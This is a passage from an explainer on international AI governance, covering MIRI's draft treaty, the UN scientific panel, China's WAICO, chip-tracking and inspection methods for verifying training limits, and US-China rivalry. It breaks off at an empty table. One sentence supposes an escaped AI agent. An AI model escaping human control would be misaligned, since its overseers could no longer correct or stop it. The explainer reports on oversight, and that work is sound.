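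In the United States, a research ban would probably end up in court. The closest precedent is the "born secret" rule, which restricts information about nuclear weapons from the moment anyone thinks of it, even outside government. In 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violated freedom of speech. A treaty cannot override the First Amendment, so courts might strike down a ban on publishing AI algorithms even if 67 senators voted for the treaty.

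AI progress has also made part of the draft out of date. The draft says that, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that running existing models could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. It warns that if models could automate a large part of AI research, an agreement would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. In September 2026, Amodei warned that AI was already speeding up its own development, which by the draft's reasoning means that its limits on training would no longer be enough.

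### Who would enforce it against Washington or Beijing?

American senators would probably find Article XII the hardest part to accept. It would let any member sabotage or bomb the data centers of a country, including a non-member, if there were credible evidence that the country was trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, members would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They would have to explain any attack publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the danger had passed. They could not use an attack as an excuse to seize territory.

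These powers might deter a small country, but attacking a nuclear-armed country's data centers could start the kind of war that the agreement aims to prevent. The council would be little help in a dispute between its two original members, the United States and China, because it acts only by consensus. Either country could block a finding that it had cheated, or an inspection of its own territory. The other country's options would then be to do nothing, leave the agreement or act alone.

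A country would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving the agreement, and during that time the council and the technical body could take steps to ensure that it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. A future president might be able to announce withdrawal without asking Congress, but the United States would still have to cooperate for a year while inspectors tried to limit what American companies could do afterward.

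MIRI suggests that governments adopt its draft in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for certain attacks and would begin tracking their own chips. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs. They would negotiate verifiable limits only after taking these steps. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to create in September 2026 resembles one of the early steps, but neither government has said it intends to take the later ones.

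## Could an international body oversee powerful AI?

An international body could oversee powerful AI only if the leading AI countries gave it the authority, and none of them has offered to. The UN has set up a scientific panel and an annual forum, and China has founded an organization that promises to spread AI to poorer countries. None of these can inspect a laboratory or stop a training run. Governments have usually found it easier to create bodies that study a danger or set standards than bodies that restrict what powerful countries build.

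### Which existing bodies could it copy?

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, sorted the possible work into four institutions:

- a commission that would report what scientists agree on about AI's risks and benefits
- a governance organization that would set safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps check compliance
- a "collaborative" that would build or buy advanced AI and share it with countries that lack it
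- a safety project that would bring researchers together to make AI more reliable

Several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that such institutions would affect. But the researchers found serious problems with all four ideas and did not claim they were the best options.

The table matches six jobs with the closest existing body. It adds emergency response, which is not on Ho and colleagues' list.

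| Job | Closest model | Where the match fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assess the science | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | AI changes faster than the panel can report, and companies keep much of the evidence private |
| Set standards | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | An aircraft design lasts for decades, while a frontier model can be out of date within a year |
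| Inspect | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Few people need enriched uranium, but more than a billion use AI |
| License | International Seabed Authority | A mining ship is easy to see, and a training run is not |
| Respond to emergencies | World Health Organization | Malicious software can spread in minutes, and the companies have most of the expertise |
| Build AI jointly | CERN, the European physics laboratory | CERN publishes its results, but a powerful model is a valuable secret |

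Governments find the IPCC hard to dismiss because they approve its main summaries line by line. But a full round of its reports takes more than five years, and an AI report that took that long would describe models no longer in use. According to Ho and colleagues, one recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 papers. Research on the dangers of advanced AI was much thinner when they wrote, which would give governments more freedom to nominate experts who suited them. Ho and colleagues suggested that smaller, less formal panels might keep up with AI better. Scientific authority also doesn't guarantee American participation, since Trump announced in January 2026 that the United States would leave the IPCC.

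The International Civil Aviation Organization takes about two years to adopt a typical new standard. It can't ground an aircraft, so it relies on its members to enforce its standards. An AI body with the same powers would also rely on its members for enforcement.

Advocates often call for an AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose compulsory inspections mainly cover countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The United States, China and the three other nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty admit inspectors only to civilian sites that they offer. An AI agency would instead have to focus on the United States and China, because the most capable systems are there. The IAEA also can't punish violations itself, so it reports them to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto.

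The International Seabed Authority, which licenses mineral exploration on the deep ocean floor outside national waters, is a discouraging example of international licensing. The United States never joined the treaty that created it, and in 2025 Trump ordered American officials to speed up their own permits for mining in those waters. A company that disliked an AI licensing body might also find a government willing to bypass it.

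CERN shows that countries can share an enormous scientific project, but Ho and colleagues would copy it only for safety research. Even a joint safety project would require access to companies' models, and a visiting researcher could steal the parameters. Some work avoids this risk, because testers can question a model remotely and researchers studying its inner workings can often use an older one. The project could also draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them.

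*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together. Joint training would reduce competition among the partners, but China might see the alliance as racing against it.

Sharing a jointly built model could reward countries for accepting safety rules. However, a model good enough to make countries want to join might be too dangerous to share with all of them.

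### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. The offer began with the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer did much to write. The report argued that inspections alone would fail if each country ran its own uranium mines and processing plants, because the same plants could supply power stations or bombs. It proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own or manage the dangerous activities everywhere. Any national plant of that kind would then be a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to guess its owners' intentions.

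President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to a UN commission on June 14. Baruch kept the proposed authority but added that violators must face swift punishment and that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system of control was working.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out controls separately. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto. It also objected that an authority with a pro-American majority would control part of the Soviet economy. Under the American plan, the United States would keep its bombs during the transition and would still know how to make them afterward.

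At the end of December, the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The talks dragged on, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Better terms might not have saved the plan, because in August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he probably would not have stopped it. It also didn't help that the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks, and soon afterward passed a law that stopped it from sharing nuclear secrets even with its allies.

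An AI agreement could fail over the same question of who goes first. The leading country wants working controls before it gives anything up, while the trailing country sees those controls as a way to keep it behind. But the gap is much smaller this time, since the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. The United States therefore has less to lose by sharing control, and China has less reason to fear staying behind permanently.

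Ho and colleagues list the Atomic Development Authority as one model for an international AI collaborative. The comparison is weaker on ownership, because governments controlled nearly all atomic work in 1946. To own the frontier AI laboratories today, an authority would have to take them over from some of the world's most valuable companies.

### What the UN has set up

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes UNGA Decision to Establish New Mechanisms* (2025). The panel is the closest thing to an IPCC for AI. At a United Nations press conference on the panel, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed its 40 members, who serve as individuals. The United States voted against appointing them.

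The panel must publish a report every year, much more often than the IPCC does. In June 2026, it warned that AI could do catastrophic damage with or without deliberate misuse, according to *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, an article from the UN's information office for Western Europe (UNRIC). Such a warning may influence governments, but the panel has no power to demand evidence from companies. The General Assembly also limited both new bodies to non-military AI, which excludes the systems that rival governments may fear most.

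The Dialogue is a meeting where governments, companies and researchers can exchange practices, make their rules more compatible and share news of significant incidents, UN News (2025) reported. It first met in Geneva on July 6–7, 2026. All UN members can take part, but they don't have to adopt anything discussed there. The Trump administration's general objection to global governance of AI applies to the Dialogue too, although the Dialogue has no power to impose rules on American companies.

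### China's organization

Ten days after the Dialogue opened, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent organization that will promote AI cooperation and governance and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair." The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* that WAICO had 38 members by August. China hoped to add many more, mostly from the Global South, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026).

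WAICO's main functions are to align technical standards, make AI products work together and support open-source AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states. Those functions don't include inspecting laboratories or limiting training. The think tank CEIAS concluded that WAICO treats AI governance largely as giving AI capabilities to countries that lack them. This approach may appeal to governments more worried about missing out on AI than about losing control of it.

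WAICO was not yet fully operational in November, when China became the first member to ratify its agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

The U.S. government treats WAICO as a competitor. The State Department drafted a letter urging 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI to "choose deliberately" between the two camps. ChinaTechNews.com's *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026), citing a Reuters account of the draft, reported that countries that joined China's organization would probably lose their place in the American-led coalition. China's foreign ministry replied that every country could choose its own partners.

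If countries do choose sides, a universal body will be harder to create later. WAICO could still help a future agreement by helping dozens of governments learn to write and apply AI rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi had proposed in 2023, which suggests he did not see it as a threat to the UN's own work.

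### Two calls for an agreement in 2027

On November 23, 2026, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres urged countries to set up independent oversight and, within a year, develop a framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted credible ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The next day, he told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems," according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

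A year might be enough to negotiate rules on reporting incidents. Governments wrote the convention on nuclear accident warnings within five months of Chernobyl, but they spent more than a decade negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, which includes inspections. Guterres can't make governments negotiate, and his term ends on December 31, so his successor will have to take over the effort. The Trump administration's main objection is to the independent oversight that Guterres wants.

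Many of the governments he needs also have other priorities. Participants in Barbados supported keeping frontier AI under human control, but they also wanted governments, companies and charities to pay for shared pools of AI chips in poorer regions. A universal agreement would probably have to include something similar.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a different route on November 30. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants the group's members to agree on a "Manchester Compact." The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

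- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Britain's AI Security Institute will publish suggested international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The announcement does not propose a new agency or a limit on training. The institute could still do some of an international body's technical work without a treaty, though other governments would have to trust a British agency to do it fairly.

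No one can now guarantee what the first guardrail requires. The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If governments took the guardrail literally, they would have to stop some development until the methods improved, but they are more likely to treat it as an aim.

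Britain also plans to seek an international agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham may find it harder to persuade other countries to accept rules that Britain has not adopted, and a stalled negotiation could delay the British law too.

The G20 includes the United States, China and the European Union, so it could bring together the governments that matter most. It has no permanent staff, and because it works by consensus, Trump could block the compact. Washington has already asked the group not to govern AI. Burnham's office mentioned his conversations with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind but none with Trump. Washington might still accept a short statement that humans must keep control, since Treasury Secretary Bessent described the November understanding with China in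 similar terms.

### Every country, or only a few?

A body that includes every country is likely to be slower. Suppose that a rule needs every member's consent and that each member has an independent 99% chance of giving it. The chance that all of them agree is

- 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% in a club of ten
- 0.99¹⁹³ ≈ 14% among the UN's 193 members.

Real governments influence one another, so the true figures would differ. A universal body could also decide by majority vote, but a powerful country that lost a vote might ignore the result or leave.

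The same arithmetic applies to leaks. If each member had a 1% chance of leaking a dangerous test in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 10% in the club and 86% in the universal body. The universal body could reduce that risk by letting only a few of its own staff see sensitive material, as the IAEA does with some of its inspection records. A small club would carry risks too, because it would have to include China to cover most frontier development, and American officials would probably worry more about sharing a secret with China than with a hundred smaller countries.

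A universal body has a stronger claim to make rules for everyone than a smaller club of countries does. Guterres argued in Shanghai that AI must not be left to "a handful of countries or a handful of companies." Wide membership also has practical value, because a company could move its computers to a country outside the club. Ho and colleagues say a club can make decisions more easily at first, but warn that it may struggle to recruit other countries later.

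Some clubs have overcome that problem. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, has only about 40 members, but many other countries follow its standards because they see them as in their own interest and because banks are wary of countries on its blacklist. The United States helped found it in 1989 without a treaty. A similar AI club could pressure outsiders by controlling access to chips, since only a few countries make the most advanced ones and the machines that produce them.

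The United States would be more likely to join a club, especially one in which it had a veto. But the Senate has accepted international inspection before, with support from both parties. In 1969, under a Republican president, a Democratic Senate approved the Non-Proliferation Treaty by 83 votes to 15. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors visit private American chemical plants, passed a Republican Senate by 74 to 26 in 1997, when the president was a Democrat.

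Those treaties required less of the United States than a strict AI agreement would. The first let the country keep its nuclear weapons, and it had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons before it joined the second. An AI body with power over frontier training would restrict an industry in which the United States leads and expects to make a great deal of money.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also shows that a small group can start an agreement that other countries join later. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of the text together, 22 years after the Baruch Plan, and nearly every country eventually signed. Both superpowers already had large arsenals, and the treaty did not require them to give those up first. Many countries without nuclear weapons still resent that bargain. An AI agreement that let American and Chinese companies keep their most capable systems while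 forbidding everyone else to build them would probably draw the same complaint.

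## How could countries check that others keep their word?

Countries can already check some promises about large AI data centers, using chip sales records, satellites, inspectors and informants. They can't yet reliably check what the computers inside are doing without exposing a company's secrets, because most methods for that are still designs or prototypes. Undeclared sites are the hardest to find, and finding them will get harder if dangerous training comes to need fewer chips.

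### What inspectors need to know

To check compliance with limits on training, inspectors would need to find out where AI chips are, what they are computing, and whether the model a company releases is the one it declared. They would start with declarations, in which companies confidentially report which large groups of chips they own and how they use them.

A company could lie in its declaration, leave out some of its work, or own a data center it never mentioned. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a cheater will target whichever part of the system is easiest to get around. Suppose inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a false report but a 30% chance of finding a hidden data center. A careful cheater would hide a data center, so the whole system would be only about 30% effective.

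Checking a released model is simpler in principle. A computer can turn the model's parameter file into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single number in the file. Inspectors could compare the hash of the model they tested with the hash of the one on the company's servers, then reproduce a sample of the answers given to customers to confirm that the servers use that file. Questioning only the public product would miss models that a company uses only internally, and a dishonest company might recognize the inspectors and give them special treatment.

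Much of this field builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model. Shavit compared AI chips to uranium plants because finding either one doesn't reveal what it is used for. The same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. He proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, that developers keep records explaining each snapshot, and that governments track chips from the factory so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

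Baker and colleagues extended this into six layers: security features in the chips, devices that read network traffic, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could eventually check compliance largely on its own, so a flaw in one would not ruin the whole system. The table covers these and some simpler methods.

| Method | What it can detect | Readiness | Secrets it exposes |
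| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Production and sales records | Chips that never reach their declared owner | Usable now | Customers and order sizes |
| Location checks | Chips that have moved to another region | One to four years, by different estimates | Rough locations |
| Satellite images and power data | Large undeclared sites | Usable now | Few |
| On-site inspection | Missing or extra chips at a known site | Usable now | Equipment and layout |
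| Devices that record workloads | Undeclared work at a known site | Mostly research | Models, data and code, unless well protected |
| Re-running samples of training | False accounts of how a company trained a model | Research | Training data and parameters, unless well protected |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Usable now, with uncertain results | Whatever staff reveal beyond the agreed questions |

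### Following the chips

New advanced AI chips are fairly easy to count because very few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential to producing the chips. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip before it was sold.

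Chips already in use are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But it identified the buildings for only about 15% of all the chips, because it looked only for large sites. Governments could trace more chips with confidential sales records, although hundreds of thousands, possibly millions, have no known owner.

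Sales records can also be false. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates document checks as low in effectiveness because people can forge papers and hide behind complicated company structures. Chips often pass through distributors and small resellers, and the original seller is usually not responsible for what happens after that.

A location check can show roughly where a chip is without relying on paperwork. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip shows that the chip is within about 1,000 kilometers of the server. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location. The check exposes very little information, but it can't show what the chip is computing, and it doesn't work while the chip is in a box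 in a warehouse.

Avellar and Grunewald think governments could introduce such location checks on chips in about a year. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) also considered them highly feasible but expected them to take two to four years. They warned that the checks are not very precise. The checks can show whether a chip sold to Malaysia is now in northern China, but not which building it is in.

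### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require checks on exported chips. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, a location-tracking bill. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on the advanced chips the bill covers, so that officials could tell whether someone had illegally diverted them.

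Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Commerce could choose inspections or statements from the companies as the mechanism instead of a location signal. The law could therefore lead to near-constant tracking or to little more than extra paperwork. Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that the text calls the inspections "periodic", which doesn't mean random, and that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming has time to prepare.

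The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account.

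The bill was close to becoming law in early December. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, a Republican, gave the last approval needed to add three export-control bills to the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defense bill on December 8. The House's defense bill includes the Chip Security Act, and Congress was on track to pass the new export controls within days with support from both parties, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

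Because the act covers exported chips, it would help the United States check on other countries but would not help them check on the United States. China, for example, would learn nothing about American data centers. Still, Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a chance to test methods that an international agreement could use later. By then, companies would have built the tracking tools, and negotiators would know how well they worked.

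### Looking for data centers from outside

Satellites can find large data centers without anyone's permission. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a big site needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building that size. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that satellites can reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A computer program that searched satellite images found every data center above that size in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. Smaller sites are harder to identify because they use the same sort of cooling as hotels and hospitals.

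Electricity records have a similar limit. Unlike most offices, data centers use a lot of power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills. By one estimate, the world has 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors would also need the local power company's help, which a government hiding something would not allow.

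Whether a 10-megawatt detection limit is good enough depends on the rule. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100 chips would take about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Satellites would therefore probably detect a site big enough to break a 10²⁶ limit in less than nine months, unless its owner took steps to hide it. But a site with 1,000 chips could reach the 10²⁴ limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about a month, and satellites would probably miss it. The strictest proposals are thus the hardest to verify, which is one reason MIRI's draft also controls chips and research.

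### Sending inspectors

On-site inspection is the most established way to check that declared chips are where they should be. Inspectors compare serial numbers with the records and check that the equipment works. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, but it is also expensive and intrusive. Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, in a scheme that allegedly included deceiving inspectors. Video inspections cost less but are easier to fake.

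Inspectors don't have to check everything. Suppose 5% of a large site's records are false and inspectors check 60 of them at random. Each check has a 95% chance of landing on a true record, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.046 ≈ 95%.

Sixty random checks work about as well for 100,000 records as for 10,000, provided that inspectors can recognize a false record. The share of records that are false matters much more than the total number. If 1% were false, 60 checks would find a false record 45% of the time, and inspectors would need about 300 checks to raise that to 95%.

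The calculation doesn't cover undeclared sites, because inspectors choose only from records at declared ones. If a country declared 20 data centers and hid another, inspectors could check every record at all 20 and still have no chance of finding the hidden one. They would need other evidence, such as missing chips, a satellite image or an informant.

Shavit used similar reasoning to estimate how many inspectors the world would need. He assumed there were 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and that inspectors wanted a 90% chance of catching a forbidden training run of about 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. They would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. But the number of inspections grows in proportion to the world's total computing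 power, and a limit ten times lower would require about ten times as many.

Owners who don't want foreigners in their data centers could remove any parts that store data, then send the selected chips to a neutral site. That would protect the data centers' secrets, but the owners would be without the chips for a while.

### Recording what the chips do

Counting chips doesn't reveal what they are computing. The most direct way to find out would be for the chips to keep their own records. Some already have a feature called confidential computing, which can keep data secret while the chip runs a program that both sides have approved. In principle, a chip could sign a certificate linking a model to the code and data that produced it, without revealing either. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested part of this idea in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined that used the technology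 to run confidential safety evaluations.

The country under inspection has the chips and plenty of time to tamper with them. Researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of several leading companies' chips. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technology. Flaws in the hardware itself usually can't be fixed after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

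Separate devices would avoid some of these problems, because both countries could examine their design and attach them to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamped hash of all data that enters or leaves a data center, while the company keeps the data. Inspectors could later ask the company to show that its declared work matched the hashes, and unexplained traffic would suggest undeclared work. The method doesn't address undeclared data centers.

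Power meters could provide a cruder check. If a site used more electricity than its declared work required, inspectors would ask why. But if the meters could measure computing only to within 5%, a site with 100,000 H100 chips could hide the work of 5,000 of them, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about two months. Meters are therefore better suited to enforcing a high limit on training runs than a low one. Measuring more precisely might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of sensors.

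Recording devices also pose the biggest risk to secrets, since a device that can read a data center's traffic could be used to steal a model. Baker and colleagues suggest sending the recordings to a small group of computers that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply and run the computers, while the inspected country would control everything that left the building. The computers could receive a lot of data but would send out only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail." Nobody has yet built such a facility for checking an AI agreement.

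### Repeating part of the training

Inspectors could also test a company's account of its training by repeating some of the training. Companies regularly save copies of a model as they train it. If a company had saved 1,000 copies, inspectors could choose ten at random, rerun the training from each one to the next saved copy with the declared data and settings, and check whether they got the same result. That would take about 1% of the computing power used in the original training run.

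Shavit's snapshots would connect this account to the chips. The developer would have to show which training run produced each snapshot, and Shavit thought it might be very hard to invent a false history that led to exactly the same numbers. This is plausible but unproven. Even an honest repeat of the training run may not match exactly, because of tiny differences in how chips calculate, so inspectors would have to accept results that are close enough. Researchers don't yet know whether a cheater could exploit that allowance.

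Repeating the training would also require the company's data, code and parameters, which are among its most valuable secrets. A company would probably agree only if the work were done on jointly guarded computers. Until those exist, this method is more useful to domestic regulators, whom companies already trust with some confidential information, than to China and the United States for checking each other.

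### Asking the people who know

A secret AI project would need many workers, and some of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors credited in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and 1,254 in Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini, and those lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centers. An agreement could let employees see what their employer had declared, meet inspectors regularly in private and receive a reward for reporting a violation. Regular meetings would make it harder for a government to silence someone without the inspectors noticing.

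Inspectors could also interview staff and compare their answers. Limiting the questions to an agreed list would protect most trade secrets. Interviews and whistleblower programs need no new technology, so governments could start them sooner than most other methods.

It is hard to predict how reliably employees would report violations. If each of 300 employees independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 95%. With 30 employees, it would be 26%. A government could choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely, and such a team can do more as AI takes over more of the research. Employees in an authoritarian country would also take a much greater risk by reporting, whatever the agreement promised them.

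National intelligence agencies would look for violations anyway, and they don't need the other country's cooperation to do so. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from intelligence agencies. But a government may be unwilling to reveal how it knows something, which makes its accusations hard for others to check.

### What arms control shows

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty showed that hostile powers can accept intrusive inspections. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Inspectors confirmed the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles, and each country stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for years. The banned SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the SS-25, which the treaty allowed, but inspectors could tell them apart with radiation detectors because the SS-20 carried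 three warheads and the SS-25 only one.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear inspections rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can confirm, whereas no comparable method can show that an AI system is harmful before it does harm. This is another reason to base the rules on things inspectors can count, such as chips and computing operations.

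New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. American inspectors could choose a Russian missile and count its warheads while covers hid their design. AI inspectors would want a similar arrangement that answers one question and reveals nothing else. But even well-designed inspections last only as long as both governments want them. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

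The IAEA's experience in Iraq shows the danger of undeclared sites. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq ran a secret weapons program, partly in uninspected buildings at the same complex. Afterward, the agency drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it. An AI agreement would need to give inspectors similar rights from the start, including a way to visit suspicious undeclared buildings.

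The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned the development and possession of biological weapons but set up no system to check compliance. The Soviet Union joined and secretly ran a huge weapons program. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. A scientist who defected in 1989 revealed much of the program, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Governments later spent years negotiating inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it feared that inspections would expose the secrets of its drug companies and its own biodefense work. American AI companies would probably raise the same objection.

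In some ways, large-scale AI training is easier to check than biological weapons. A biological weapons laboratory can be small and look like a vaccine laboratory, while frontier training needs thousands of chips from a few factories and enough electricity for a small town. Computers can also keep detailed records, and inspectors can repeat a calculation, which they can't do with a missile test.

AI is harder to check than missiles because it changes quickly and spreads easily. As algorithms improve, developers can train equally powerful systems at smaller sites, so checks that worked in 2027 might miss important sites by 2030. Inspectors can watch a missile being cut up, but Shavit warned that once a forbidden model existed, people could copy it undetectably. Inspectors would therefore need to catch a violation during training, which may give them only weeks.

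## How does rivalry with China and other powers stand in the way?

Rivalry with China makes binding limits on frontier AI hard to negotiate, but it hasn't stopped the two governments from talking. The United States wants to keep its narrow lead and restricts China's access to the chips it needs to catch up. Neither country wants foreigners examining its military AI. Even if the two agreed on limits, people could still download powerful open-weight models, and companies could move to countries outside the deal.

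### How far behind is China?

China's best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed models, whose developers don't release their parameters. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on an index that tracks models' progress over time. On December 3, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro had the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

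The figure depends partly on the date. The gap was 64 days on November 4, when Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes Kimi, released the parameters, and it grew by a day each day after that because no better open-weight model came out. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), so customers could use it 52 days after Fable 5.1 reached the same level. On a different index by the same testing firm, the model was behind only one closed model at the time.

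Other estimates are larger. A Mozilla report put the gap at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, where a lead has military value. All of these figures cover only released models, so the true gap between the two countries' laboratories could be larger or smaller.

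An agreement to freeze AI at its current level would be difficult whatever the size of the gap between the United States and China. If the gap is large, China would be agreeing to stay well behind, and the United States would feel less need for a deal. If the gap is small, a little cheating could reverse it. If both countries agreed to stop but the one three months behind secretly continued at its usual pace, it would catch up in three months, and inspectors who took six months to discover the project would be too late. If it had started two years behind, discovery after six months would still leave 18 months to respond. A secret project would probably advance more slowly than an open one, but a narrow lead would still require faster verification than a wide one.

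Some Republicans think even a tiny lead is worth protecting. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in June that a country with a better model for just six days could use that time to find and fix weaknesses in its software. If its rival had the model first, the rival could attack those weaknesses (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). Someone with that view would find it hard to accept any limit that delayed the United States by a week.

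The gap matters less for agreements that leave each country free to keep developing AI. A warning about an escaped AI agent is useful to the country that receives it, whether that country is ahead or behind. A ban on something neither country has built, such as superintelligence, would treat the two more equally than a freeze would. But each would need to believe that the other was not about to build it.

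### What the United States restricts

U.S. policy on chips for China has loosened and tightened several times. The table lists the main changes.

| Date | What the United States did | China's access |
| --- | --- | --- |
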